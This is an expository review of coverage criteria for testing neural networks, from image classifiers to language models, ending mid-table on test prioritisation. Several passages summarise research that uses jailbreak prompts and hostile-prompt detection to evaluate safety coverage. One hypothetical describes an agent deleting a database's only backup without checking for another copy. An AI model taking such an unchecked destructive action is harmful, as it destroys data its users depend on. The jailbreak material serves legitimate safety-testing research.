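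Harel-Canada and colleagues argue against maximising neuron coverage (NC) with an example of how little high NC can mean. Suppose a driving network has one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. One photograph containing both activates both neurons and gives full coverage. Adding a scene with just one of them, or neither, would not raise NC, so a generator that optimises only NC would have no reason to include it. The example also suggests that the term they use to raise NC may produce a particularly narrow kind of coverage.

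The range of coverage was also small in some networks. At a threshold of 0.2, the term raised DenseNet121's NC from 12.9% to about 13.8% on average. In one of the driving networks, it lowered average NC at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. A correlation calculated over such a small range is weak evidence of what would happen if coverage rose a great deal.

Harel-Canada and colleagues anticipated some of this by running the public versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest, two generators that search for inputs that activate new neurons. None of the correlations for DeepXplore was strong enough to support any of the three hoped-for relationships. Only one was for DeepTest, for balance at a threshold of 0.5. Many of the generated driving images were completely white but were still labeled with the steering angle of the original scene. The check makes it harder to blame the negative results on the added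 term alone, although it has the same problem with counting faults.

Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation rather than evidence about causes, and they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn against making it the sole objective of test generation and recommend searching for failures, naturalness and balance together.

### Coverage-guided search and gradient attacks

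A tester also needs to know whether a coverage-guided generator finds more failures than a method that ignores coverage. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared PGD with DeepHunter, which uses coverage to decide which altered images to keep. Each method produced 1,000 images for each of eight classifiers of digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers.

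PGD caused more errors than DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks, with failure rates of at least 99.8% compared with 61.7% to 94.4%. On the eighth, the photo classifier VGG-16, DeepHunter's failure rate was higher, at 94.4% against 88.7%.

Yan and colleagues also report that PGD's images were much closer to the originals, but this comparison is less reliable because they measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel. Shifting a white digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, the largest possible change, while leaving the digit readable. DeepHunter uses shifts and rotations, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure is not ideal. For the CIFAR-10 networks, DeepHunter's average distance was above 3, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so those networks must use a different pixel scale.

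A more informative experiment modified the gradient attack to limit how much it changed coverage. The attack still produced adversarial examples with almost 100% success on all the networks, so failures are easy to find without reaching new targets. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that earlier studies found failures because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage.

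Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work of Yan and colleagues with a larger network, ResNet-56, and an additional data set of satellite images. They confirmed that gradient-based methods find more failures than coverage-guided ones, with a difference far too large to be due to chance. But they also found that the two kinds of method uncover different defects, so coverage-guided tools aren't redundant. A tester who runs only PGD would miss some of the problems that a fuzzer finds by rotating, blurring or darkening images, though the same image changes might find those problems without coverage guidance.

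### Comparing robustness across networks

Researchers can look for a network's weaknesses directly with adversarial examples, but they can also measure its robustness numerically. Dong and colleagues used two such measures in a study of 100 image classifiers. They trained 14 architectures on handwritten digits and 11 of them on CIFAR-10. The architectures ranged from the small LeNet-1 to the 101-layer ResNet-101. They then attacked each of these 25 networks with three methods and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples to produce 75 more. The project took more than 6,100 GPU hours, mostly to calculate 25 measures of coverage, robustness, attack quality and the effects of retraining.

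The first robustness measure, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Dong and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the constants of the layers. If a network has two layers with constants of 3 and 4, its constant is 12, so changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.12. A low constant means a robust network, but multiplying the layers' worst cases can make the limit far higher than any change that actually occurs. The second measure, CLEVER, estimates a lower bound on the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network.

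They compared the measures using Kendall's correlation, which looks at every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose three networks have NC of 40%, 50% and 60% and CLEVER scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The second and third networks are in the same order on both measures, but the other two pairs are in opposite orders, so τ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33.

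The correlation between NC and CLEVER was between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, the network with higher coverage was also the more robust one in about 35% to 42% of pairs, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. NC did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Among the other criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) correlated positively with CLEVER, and the correlation was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

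Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every network trained for a task, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. A network in which many neurons respond to every image will have high NC with almost any suite. The negative correlation shows that high NC doesn't guarantee robustness. It doesn't show that more coverage makes a network less robust, or whether a tester should add tests that raise coverage on one particular network.

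### Retraining on the new tests

Developers can fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty line of code, but the usual remedy for a neural network is to add the failing inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data and train again. Early work on coverage reported success with this method. Yan and colleagues recount that Pei and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 3% with DeepXplore's tests, and that Kim, Feldt and Yoo improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5% using surprise adequacy. Neither figure shows that coverage was responsible, since training on more varied or more difficult images may help regardless of coverage.

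Dong and colleagues checked whether larger gains in coverage go with larger gains in robustness. For each of the 75 retrained networks, they calculated how much the test set's coverage rose when they added the adversarial examples, and how much the network's robustness changed after retraining. Across all the criteria, the only correlation they found was on CIFAR-10, where larger gains in top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) went with smaller gains in CLEVER.

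Dong and colleagues suggest two reasons why raising coverage may not make a network more robust. The criteria may be too weak to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones, and retraining may produce a rather different network instead of repairing the old one. Retraining can change every weight, whereas a programmer's fix normally leaves the rest of the program alone. On CIFAR-10, the CLEVER robustness score improved more in networks that kept more of their original behaviour after retraining. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend designing tests to suit the method used to improve the network.

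In this study, the GoogLeNet networks often showed the opposite correlations to the LeNet and VGG ones, so an average over architectures can conceal differences. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) add in the published version, *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness*, that some adversarial images may become harmless when fractional pixel values are converted back to whole numbers. The attacks were not designed to raise coverage, so any rise was a by-product, and images chosen because they raise coverage might have worked better.

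Yan and colleagues tested whether raising coverage improves a network. From a large set of adversarial examples, they added to the training set the 250 images that raised a criterion most. They did this ten times, each time retraining the network and calculating 11 measures based on attacks. Coverage rose throughout, but none of the 11 measures improved steadily. Across all eight networks, every correlation between a coverage criterion and one of these measures was between −0.4 and 0.4.

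Steady improvement is a demanding standard, because training involves chance and a network that is generally becoming more robust may still get slightly worse in one step. The weak correlations are better evidence. But the amount of new data was small. For the digits, 2,500 images are only about 4% of the original training set, which may be too few to have much effect, whichever images a tester chooses.

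Yan and colleagues also compared retraining on coverage-guided images with adversarial training, which generates new PGD examples throughout training. The table shows accuracy for one network per data set, with the original accuracy calculated from the changes they report.

| Network | Training | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | Original | 98.6% | 87.9% | 0% |
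| | Coverage-guided | 98.7% | 90.3% | 0% |
| | PGD | 97.6% | 91.3% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Original | 91.8% | 59.1% | 0% |
| | Coverage-guided | 75.4% | 60.5% | 0.1% |
| | PGD | 86.7% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| SADL-1 (house numbers) | Original | 89.7% | 76.1% | 0% |
| | Coverage-guided | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| | PGD | 85.8% | 71.3% | 46.6% |

Each method mainly helped against the kind of change used in its training. Coverage-guided retraining left every network with almost no protection against PGD, except for a VGG-16 that ended up at 10% accuracy on everything, which is chance level for ten classes. Yan and colleagues attribute that collapse to the large changes in the DeepHunter images. PGD training protected considerably against PGD but made all the photo and house-number networks slightly worse on the coverage-guided images.

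The coverage-guided method's one advantage on house numbers was that it raised accuracy on ordinary images by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the three networks, while PGD training lowered it. This may be the more useful result for a developer worried about unusual lighting or camera angles rather than attackers. But the comparison can't separate the effect of coverage from that of the rotations, blurring and other changes. That would require retraining on images made with the same changes but chosen without regard to coverage.

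Yang and colleagues came close to this control. They divided the generated examples into those that raised coverage and those that left it unchanged, then retrained networks on each. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures. This is the most direct evidence that coverage added nothing to retraining, at least in these networks, but it does not rule out a small benefit.

Yang and colleagues also looked into why PGD training fails to fix the defects that coverage-guided tools find. Yan and colleagues had suspected that the cause was the kind of change made to the inputs, because PGD follows gradients while fuzzers can make changes that have no useful gradient. Yang and colleagues restricted the tools to changes that do have gradients, but PGD training still did not fix the defects, so the reason remains unclear.

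Byun and colleagues found a slight benefit from retraining, which is mild evidence in the other direction. They chose existing images instead of generating new ones, and naturally different road images may be more useful for retraining than altered copies of familiar ones.

### Results since 2022

Later studies have changed the evidence on guiding a search more than the evidence on retraining. In the strongest positive result, Yuan and colleagues found far more misclassified images with a search guided by NLC than with random changes. They counted failing images rather than distinct faults, so their result is open to the same objection as Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment, but they included the random baseline that most earlier comparisons lacked. The negative findings on NC therefore don't necessarily apply to every measure of internal activity.

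Yan et al. (2020), a different group from the Yan and colleagues above, also drew some positive conclusions in a version revised in 2023. They found that structural criteria such as NC and non-structural ones such as surprise coverage complement each other. But they studied how effective test suites are, which doesn't settle whether raising coverage makes a suite better.

The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* still reports a weak link between coverage and robustness, and repeats the finding that retraining on inputs that raise coverage does not necessarily make a network more robust. These findings come from image models, mostly small ones, and none of the studies by Harel-Canada, Dong or Yan and their colleagues included a transformer. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much coverage rises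 when adversarial inputs are added to a language model's test suite. A tester would need the reverse experiment, which is to raise a language model's coverage on purpose and count the additional faults found.

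## Measuring coverage in language models

To measure coverage in a language model, a tester has to decide which outputs count as neurons, how to reduce a whole text to one activation per neuron, and which criteria the available hardware can handle. Researchers have made all three choices differently, so their coverage figures are rarely comparable.

### Which outputs count as neurons

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. A stack of blocks updates these lists. Each block contains an attention module, which uses parallel units called heads to combine information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

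Ren and colleagues count four sets of outputs in each transformer block as neurons: the concatenated outputs of the attention heads, those outputs after a linear layer mixes them, the middle layer of the feed-forward network, and its final output. They leave out the queries, keys and values from which each head computes its output. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the four sets contain 4,096, 4,096, 11,008 and 4,096 neurons, for a total of 745,472 across 32 blocks.

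Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, count only each module's final output and score the attention and feed-forward modules separately, which gives 131,072 neurons of each type in the same model. When they added 500 prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety training to 1,500 ordinary ones, neuron coverage (NC) in the attention modules rose by 15.2% of its earlier value on average over four models, compared with 3.0% in the feed-forward modules. About 65% of the neurons in Ren and colleagues' count of Llama 2 belong to the feed-forward networks, so a single figure for the whole model may mostly reflect the modules whose coverage changed less.

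### One activation per text

A neuron in a transformer produces one activation for every token, so the tester has to reduce them to one value. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "not", and its activations on the six words of "The drug does not help children" are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.4, 0.1 and 0.2. At a threshold of 1, the neuron counts as covered if the tester takes the highest activation, but not if the tester takes the average (0.5) or the last word's activation (0.2). The average also depends on the length of the text. If the same word appeared in a text of 60 words and the neuron output 0.1 on all the others, the average would be 0.14.

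Ren and colleagues average over all input tokens, by analogy with channel pooling in image networks. They argue that this reduces noise and works for every type of transformer. But many adversarial texts differ from the original by a typo in one word, which has little effect on the average of a long text.

Zhou and colleagues measured coverage on only the last token of the prompt, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then, and on the next ten tokens the models generated. In the three larger models, the difference in coverage between adding hostile prompts and adding paraphrases of ordinary ones shrank as the answer went on.

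*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) checks neuron activations separately for each generated token. Its most lenient criterion counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds the threshold on at least one token of an answer. A stricter version requires this to happen more than a set number of times. The lenient criterion counts even brief activations, but it saturates easily. With 1,000 tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, coverage reached 91% when the tests were developed from a single category of question and 99.6% when they were developed from all categories.

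### Which criteria are affordable

The memory a criterion needs grows with the number of neurons rather than parameters, so NC needs little memory even for a large model. For Llama 2, it needs only 745,472 yes-or-no records. NLC, which measures how the neurons of a layer vary together, needs one matrix per layer. For the four sets of outputs above, these matrices hold about 5.5 billion values, or 22 gigabytes at four bytes each, which is large but feasible.

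The bigger obstacle is finding each neuron's training range, which *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) all require. A language model's training set may contain trillions of tokens. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data. Recording only each neuron's highest and lowest activation would avoid the storage but still require running the model on the entire training set.

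The two groups drew nearly opposite conclusions about what is practical:

| Criterion | Zhou and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | used | used | Threshold has to suit the model |
| NLC | used | used | One large matrix per layer |
| KMNC, NBC, SNAC | rejected | used | Ranges from the training data |
| Top-*k* coverage and patterns | used | rejected | Sorting every layer, storing patterns |
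| Causality-aware coverage | rejected | used on three layers | One statistical test per connection |
| Neuron path coverage | rejected | rejected | Designed for classifiers |

Their reasons differ because the models differ. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their models, meaning they trained them further on a specific task. The data for such a task is small enough to run through the model, but the training set for a general chatbot is too large.

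Even the criteria that are practical to compute need separate settings for each model. Zhou and colleagues used NC thresholds of 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for their four models because the models' activations differ greatly in scale. Top-*k* patterns were not much use even at *k* = 1. In the attention modules of two of the models, every one of the 1,500 prompts produced a different pattern, so the number of patterns only reflected the number of prompts.

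### Adversarial texts and harmless noise

Ren and colleagues ran the most thorough test of coverage on transformers. They used six models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters to Llama with 7 billion, on two generation tasks (translation and summarisation) and four classification tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

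For each classifier, they took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with every class equally represented, and made two altered versions of the set. In the adversarial version, small changes to letters or words made the model give a wrong answer. In the noisy version, similar changes left its answer the same. In one of their examples from the duplicate-question task, changing "How" to "Htow" is harmless noise, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flips the answer. They added each version to the original texts and compared the rise in coverage. The table shows this rise in percentage points for some of the criteria, with noise on the left and adversarial texts on the right. Decoder models, such as Llama and GPT-2, generate text one token at a time, encoder models, such as BERT, process a whole text at once, and T5 combines the two.

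| Criterion | Decoder | Encoder | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| KMNC, *k* = 100 | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8, 22.6 | 19.4, 20.1 | 20.6, 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |

Adversarial texts raised coverage only slightly more than harmless noise did. The paper gives the average difference as 0.32 percentage points in its abstract and 0.28 in its results, while its 33 printed pairs of figures (11 combinations of criterion and setting for each of three designs) give 0.23. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. By the printed figures, coverage rose by an average of 4.6 points with noise and 4.8 with adversarial texts, so noise produced about 95% of the gain without causing any new mistakes.

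The average hides some variation. In 16 of the 33 cases, the adversarial gain was significantly larger than the noise gain over five repeated samples, so the difference is probably real for several criteria. In the decoder models, adversarial texts raised NC at the 0.75 threshold by more than twice as much as noise did. Even so, a tester who saw coverage rise by four points could not tell whether the new tests exposed mistakes or merely contained misspellings.

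The experiment also lacks a comparison with 5,000 new, unaltered texts. The SNAC figures suggest that these might have raised coverage about as much as the adversarial texts did. Before any additions, ordinary test texts pushed 45% to 50% of the neurons in Llama 2, BERT and T5 above their supposed training maximum, compared with 4.7% in the image network ResNet50. Figures this high suggest that the training ranges were measured on a sample of about 5,000 texts. If so, a neuron's highest activation would be equally likely to occur in the sample or in an equally large test suite, and SNAC would be about 50%. Adding 5,000 ordinary texts would double the suite and raise SNAC to about 67%, which is within the 62% to 70% measured on the classification tasks with the adversarial texts.

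Saturation was also a problem. On the original texts, NC at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 was 100%, 99.9% and 83% in BERT, and 97%, 60% and 37% in Llama 2. Only the highest threshold left much room for coverage to increase in BERT, and that threshold may not suit other models.

NLC had the opposite problem. It fell in all 13 cases where Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts to the originals, for example from 0.188 to 0.154 in T5. The NLC variant that updates only upward, whose value depends on the order of the tests, rose in nine cases and fell in four.

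### Variety and balance

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites made of slightly altered copies of a small subset. The paper gives the size of this subset as 10% of the originals in one place and 100 texts in another. One suite was as large as the original and the other was several times larger. A criterion passed if it ranked the original suite highest, the larger suite of copies next and the smaller one last.

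The paper reports that the expected ranking held in 26 of 33 classification cases and 18 of 22 generation cases. That makes 44 of 55, although the paper's summary gives 44 of 56. One of the 26 should also have been counted as a failure, because upward-only NLC gave the varied suite 0.479 on T5 and the larger suite of copies 0.481. The corrected total is 43 of 55, still far better than the one in six expected from a random ranking. NBC, SNAC and causality-aware coverage passed every time, while the two versions of NLC passed in only three of their ten cases.

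A much larger but repetitive suite scored lower than a varied one, which is good evidence that coverage doesn't simply count tests. But 5,000 different texts are easy to tell apart from thousands of near-copies even without looking inside the model, so the result doesn't establish that coverage can rank two realistic suites that differ only moderately. Ren and colleagues did find that coverage rose gradually as they drew the copies from a larger subset, but they illustrate this for only one classification setting and one generation setting.

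To test the effect of class balance, they compared suites of 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 2,500 texts from each of two classes. The expected ranking, with the two-class suite highest, held in 30 of 33 cases. In T5, for example, SNAC was 33% for the small one-class suite, 37% for the large one and 50% for the two-class suite, so adding texts from a second class raised coverage much more than adding texts from the first. Two of the three exceptions were for NC in BERT, which could not rise any further.

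The experiment tested whether coverage responds to a missing class, which is an extreme form of imbalance. It did not test milder imbalance, such as a suite with 90% of its texts from one class. A tester with labelled texts can also detect imbalance by counting the texts in each class. Coverage would be more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to label, one of the uses that Ren and colleagues suggest.

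### Coverage-guided fuzzing of text

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps a fuzzer find failures. The fuzzer started with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words, until it produced 10,000 new texts. With coverage guidance, it also kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it again later. The researchers counted adversarial texts in the classification tasks and, in the generation tasks, measured the drop in BLEU, a score for how closely an output's wording matches a reference text.

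| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Time | Drop in BLEU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given | 7.11% | not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% | 2,146 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% | 2,990 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% | 3,842 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% | 7,702 s |

Using all three criteria produced 456 more adversarial texts than unguided fuzzing, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29%. The paper's abstract gives this increase, but its introduction gives 3.35%, which matches nothing in the tables. NC alone added only 15 texts, well within the variation expected between two runs of the same fuzzer.

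The gain from all three criteria is too large to be luck, but it may not come from coverage. The guided fuzzer alters some texts repeatedly, whereas the unguided one, as described, only alters the starting texts. Several changes to a sentence are more likely than one to change the model's answer, and more likely to change the sentence's meaning. A fairer comparison would let the unguided fuzzer keep some altered texts at random and alter them again.

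The unguided fuzzer had a success rate of 15.89%, so it would need about 12,870 texts to find 2,045 adversarial ones, or 2,870 more than it produced. If 265 seconds is the time that coverage adds, guidance saves time only if generating and running each extra text takes longer than about 0.09 seconds. A small classifier such as BERT is probably much faster than that on short texts, so random fuzzing could find just as many failures in the same time. Guidance might save time for a model that is slow to run.

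In *LeCov*, Xie and colleagues compared a fuzzer that kept altered prompts according to one of their nine coverage criteria with one that kept them at random. On a set of factual questions, 86% of the tests made Llama 2 fail when the lenient per-token criterion guided the search, compared with 60% when prompts were kept at random and 70% for the better of two published attack methods. Averaged over four data sets, the failure rate with their criteria was 76% on Llama 2 and 49% on the chat model Vicuna, while random selection and the two attack methods together averaged 57% and 43%.

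These results are better for coverage than Ren and colleagues', but they are less reliable because of how *LeCov* alters prompts. Its fuzzer can delete, insert and swap words at random. Ren and colleagues ruled out swaps because they can change the meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". Deleting "not" from "Which planets do not have moons?" changes the right answer, so some failures may come from damaged questions. *LeCov* also relies on other language models to judge whether an answer is untruthful or toxic, and it counts failing tests rather than distinct faults.

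### Hostile and ordinary prompts

Coverage might also help a tester judge a suite of hostile prompts. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, neuron coverage (NC) in the attention modules rose by 3.2% on average when they added 500 paraphrases of ordinary prompts and by 15.2% when they added 500 hostile ones. They take this as a sign that NC responds to attacks.

Hostile prompts may instead raise coverage simply because they are unusual texts. Two of the four models had no safety training to get around, and one of them, Pythia, had the largest rise, at 24.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the odd templates in hostile prompts may contribute. They did not add harmless prompts with equally odd wording, which would have served the same purpose as Ren and colleagues' noise.

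Activation counts can still help to spot individual hostile prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the number of active neurons in each block's attention module, and it separated hostile from ordinary prompts with an average accuracy of 93.6% across three models. It made more mistakes on ordinary questions from a data set it had not been trained on, wrongly flagging 18% of them as hostile for Pythia. Its accuracy also does not show whether a test suite with higher coverage is better.

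Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, ran a check closer to the noise control. They started with suites of harmful requests on three models of about 7 billion parameters and added either harmless instructions or hostile prompts that had succeeded. They then averaged the percentage changes in five neuron-level criteria:

| Added to the suite | Neuron-level criteria, first benchmark | Neuron-level criteria, second benchmark |
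|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions | +21.6% | +43.3% |
| Successful hostile prompts | +9.6% | +12.9% |

Harmless instructions raised average coverage far more than attacks did. The increase varied widely between criteria, since NC was already at 99% to 100% and hardly changed, while the top-*k* criteria rose a lot. These criteria therefore give higher scores to the wrong prompts if the aim is only to test safety, but harmless instructions on new subjects do add something to tests of the model's general behaviour.

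### Targets taken from learned features

Wei and colleagues therefore replaced neurons with a small number of directions related to safety. They ran a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts through each model and recorded activations in the middle layers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to reduce the activations to 64 directions. A direction is covered if at least one test prompt has a large enough value along it. They also measure coverage of pairs of directions, of which there are only 2,016.

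With this measure, adding harmless instructions raised coverage by 0.8% and 2.7% on the two benchmarks, and adding successful hostile prompts raised it by 7.7% and 17.9%. Coverage also differed by 52% between suites of 100 prompts that covered two and ten categories of harm, while the neuron-level average differed by only 1%. That small neuron-level difference seems to contradict Ren and colleagues' finding that neuron-level coverage changes when a class is added. This may be because Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned their models to tell those classes apart, while Wei and colleagues' models had not been trained to sort harmful requests into categories.

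The method's main weakness is that it depends on the calibration set. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated on two categories of harm and tested with prompts from two others, and coverage was 25% lower than for prompts from the calibration categories. They reasonably present this as evidence that the measure captures specific concepts, but it also means that a test suite full of a new type of harm can score lower than one that repeats familiar types. The thresholds can also saturate. On Qwen, ordinary harmful requests already covered 99% to 100% of the directions and all the pairs.

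Sparse autoencoders can supply coverage targets without a list of harms chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

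Features appeal to testers mainly because they can be named. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. The resulting dictionary of concepts helps to find gaps in both benchmarks and models. A tester who learned that a benchmark never activates a feature labelled "dosages for children" would know what to write next, which would not be clear from learning only that neuron 40,112 is uncovered.

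*Less is Enough* (2026) generates more varied data by targeting features that the existing data does not activate. It defines coverage over the features relevant to a task and argues that this measure is exact because each feature is either active somewhere in the data or not, while methods that group similar activations only approximate coverage. But the measure is exact only for the features the autoencoder has learned, which may not include every concept that matters.

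Features share some of neurons' practical problems. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that became active at least once as the number of prompts grew. For several autoencoders on a model's first layer, the share passed 99% after roughly ten thousand prompts. It was lower in deeper layers, where some features are rare and others, known as dead features, hardly ever activate. Coverage therefore saturates near the input, while some features in deeper layers may be impossible to activate. Covering combinations of features is also infeasible, since 16 million features form about 1.3 × 10^14 pairs. Testing whether suites that activate more features find more distinct faults would require comparing suites of equal size, as it does for neurons.

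### Long tasks, agents and closed models

Ren and colleagues studied models from 2018 to 2023 with up to 7 billion parameters. BERT, T5 and Llama 2 had similar success rates on the variety test, so size made little difference between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026. The study also cut most inputs at 128 tokens and some at 256, and averaging over tokens would probably dilute brief activations far more in a text of many thousands of tokens.

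The failures in the study were wrong labels and worse translations or summaries, and Ren and colleagues had a reference answer for each. They list prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model processes, as a problem for future work because such changes are deliberate and meaningful, unlike noise.

A language model working as an agent on a task with many steps can fail in ways that no coverage criterion targets. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and deletes the only backup of a database. The command may activate much the same neurons as one that deletes a useless temporary file. The deletion is harmful because no other copy exists, and the agent may never have checked for one. Per-token coverage such as *LeCov*'s records which neurons were active during the task, but it has no target for "deleted a file without checking for another copy". Finding this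 failure requires a test in which the backup is the only copy.

All these measures also require access to the model's activations, so Ren and colleagues studied only open models. Outside testers cannot compute coverage for a model that a company offers only as an online service.

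## Choosing tests and stating what they show

Suppose a delivery vehicle has two neural networks. A small one takes five numbers, such as the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and computes how hard to brake. A large one classifies speed-limit signs in camera images. The tester has 100,000 unlabelled images from trial runs and can afford to label 5,000 of them. Which images the tester chooses to label determines what the developer can claim afterwards.

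### Verifying the small parts first

A proof covers inputs that no test will reach, so the tester should start with the properties a verifier can check. The braking network is a good candidate, since verifiers now routinely settle queries about ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. The tester might prove that the network always brakes fully when an obstacle is less than 5 metres away and the vehicle is moving faster than 10 km/h. The developer can then claim this for every input in that range. The proof doesn't establish that 5 metres is a safe distance or that the sensor measures distance correctly.

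If the system rounds its inputs to a grid, the tester may be able to run every possible combination. With 50 possible values for each of the five inputs, there are 312.5 million combinations, which take 52 minutes to run at 100,000 a second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes this kind of exhaustive test for certifying networks in aviation. The result holds only for values on the grid, so the vehicle has to round its inputs to the same grid used in the test.

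The sign reader takes whole images as input, so a verifier can prove little more than that the reader's answer stays the same under tiny changes to particular images. The *Concept Paper* on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly describes formal methods, which include verification, as promising for checking robustness but "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research.

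### Sampling from expected use

For the sign reader, the tester can estimate how often it fails in normal use. Suppose it misreads a fraction *p* of the images it will meet. The chance that it reads *n* independent, randomly chosen images correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If every test passes, the tester can rule out any *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest *p* that remains solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to

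*p* = 3 / *n*

If a network passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a network with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a network fails less than once in a million images would take 3 million tests without a failure.

A few failures raise the bound but don't make it useless:

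| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed failure rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

The calculation doesn't involve the network's size, training or neurons, but it does require independent tests. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, and they may show only two or three signs. The tester should take each image from a different trip or, if that isn't possible, count trips instead of images.

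The overall failure rate can also be low even if the network often fails in a rare condition. If 0.5% of the recorded images show rain at night, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 15 of them. Even if the network reads all 15 correctly, the failure rate in night rain could still be as high as 18%.

The bound fails if the conditions of use change. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) tested clothing classifiers on ordinary images and on a set in which half the images had corruptions such as noise, blur or flipping. The error rate was 9.9% on the ordinary images and 27.8% on the mixed set, so it must have been about 46% on the corrupted half. A bound calculated from the ordinary images would have been far too low for corrupted images, such as those from a camera with a dirty lens.

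It also fails against an attacker, who searches for failures instead of encountering them by chance. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a digit classifier with 98.6% accuracy on ordinary images misclassified every adversarial image from a gradient attack.

Finally, the tests must be new to the network. If the tester finds failures and the developers retrain the network on them, the old sample can't show that the new version is better. The bound for the new version requires a new random sample.

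Learning theory can bound how much worse a network may perform on new data without relying on a test sample, but these bounds are of little help for a network like the sign reader. EASA wants developers to state such a bound in advance. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA acknowledges that the theoretical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. It also expects developers to check their stated bounds on the test data.

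### Choosing which images to label

The tester should draw the random sample of 3,000 images first, because removing difficult images beforehand would make the pool easier. The remaining 2,000 labels are for finding failures. Choosing the images to label at random would be inefficient here, because if the network misreads one image in 2,000, labelling 2,000 will turn up about one failure.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed ranking unlabelled inputs by the classifier's own uncertainty, so that people label the most doubtful ones first. A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the score is

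DeepGini = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities)

The score is the chance that two random draws from the classifier's class probabilities would give different classes. It is zero when the classifier puts all the probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. In Feng and colleagues' example, a classifier gives image A probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so its score is 1 − (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.62. The table ranks their four images and adds two simpler scores.

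| Image | Probabilities | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability | Gap between the top two |
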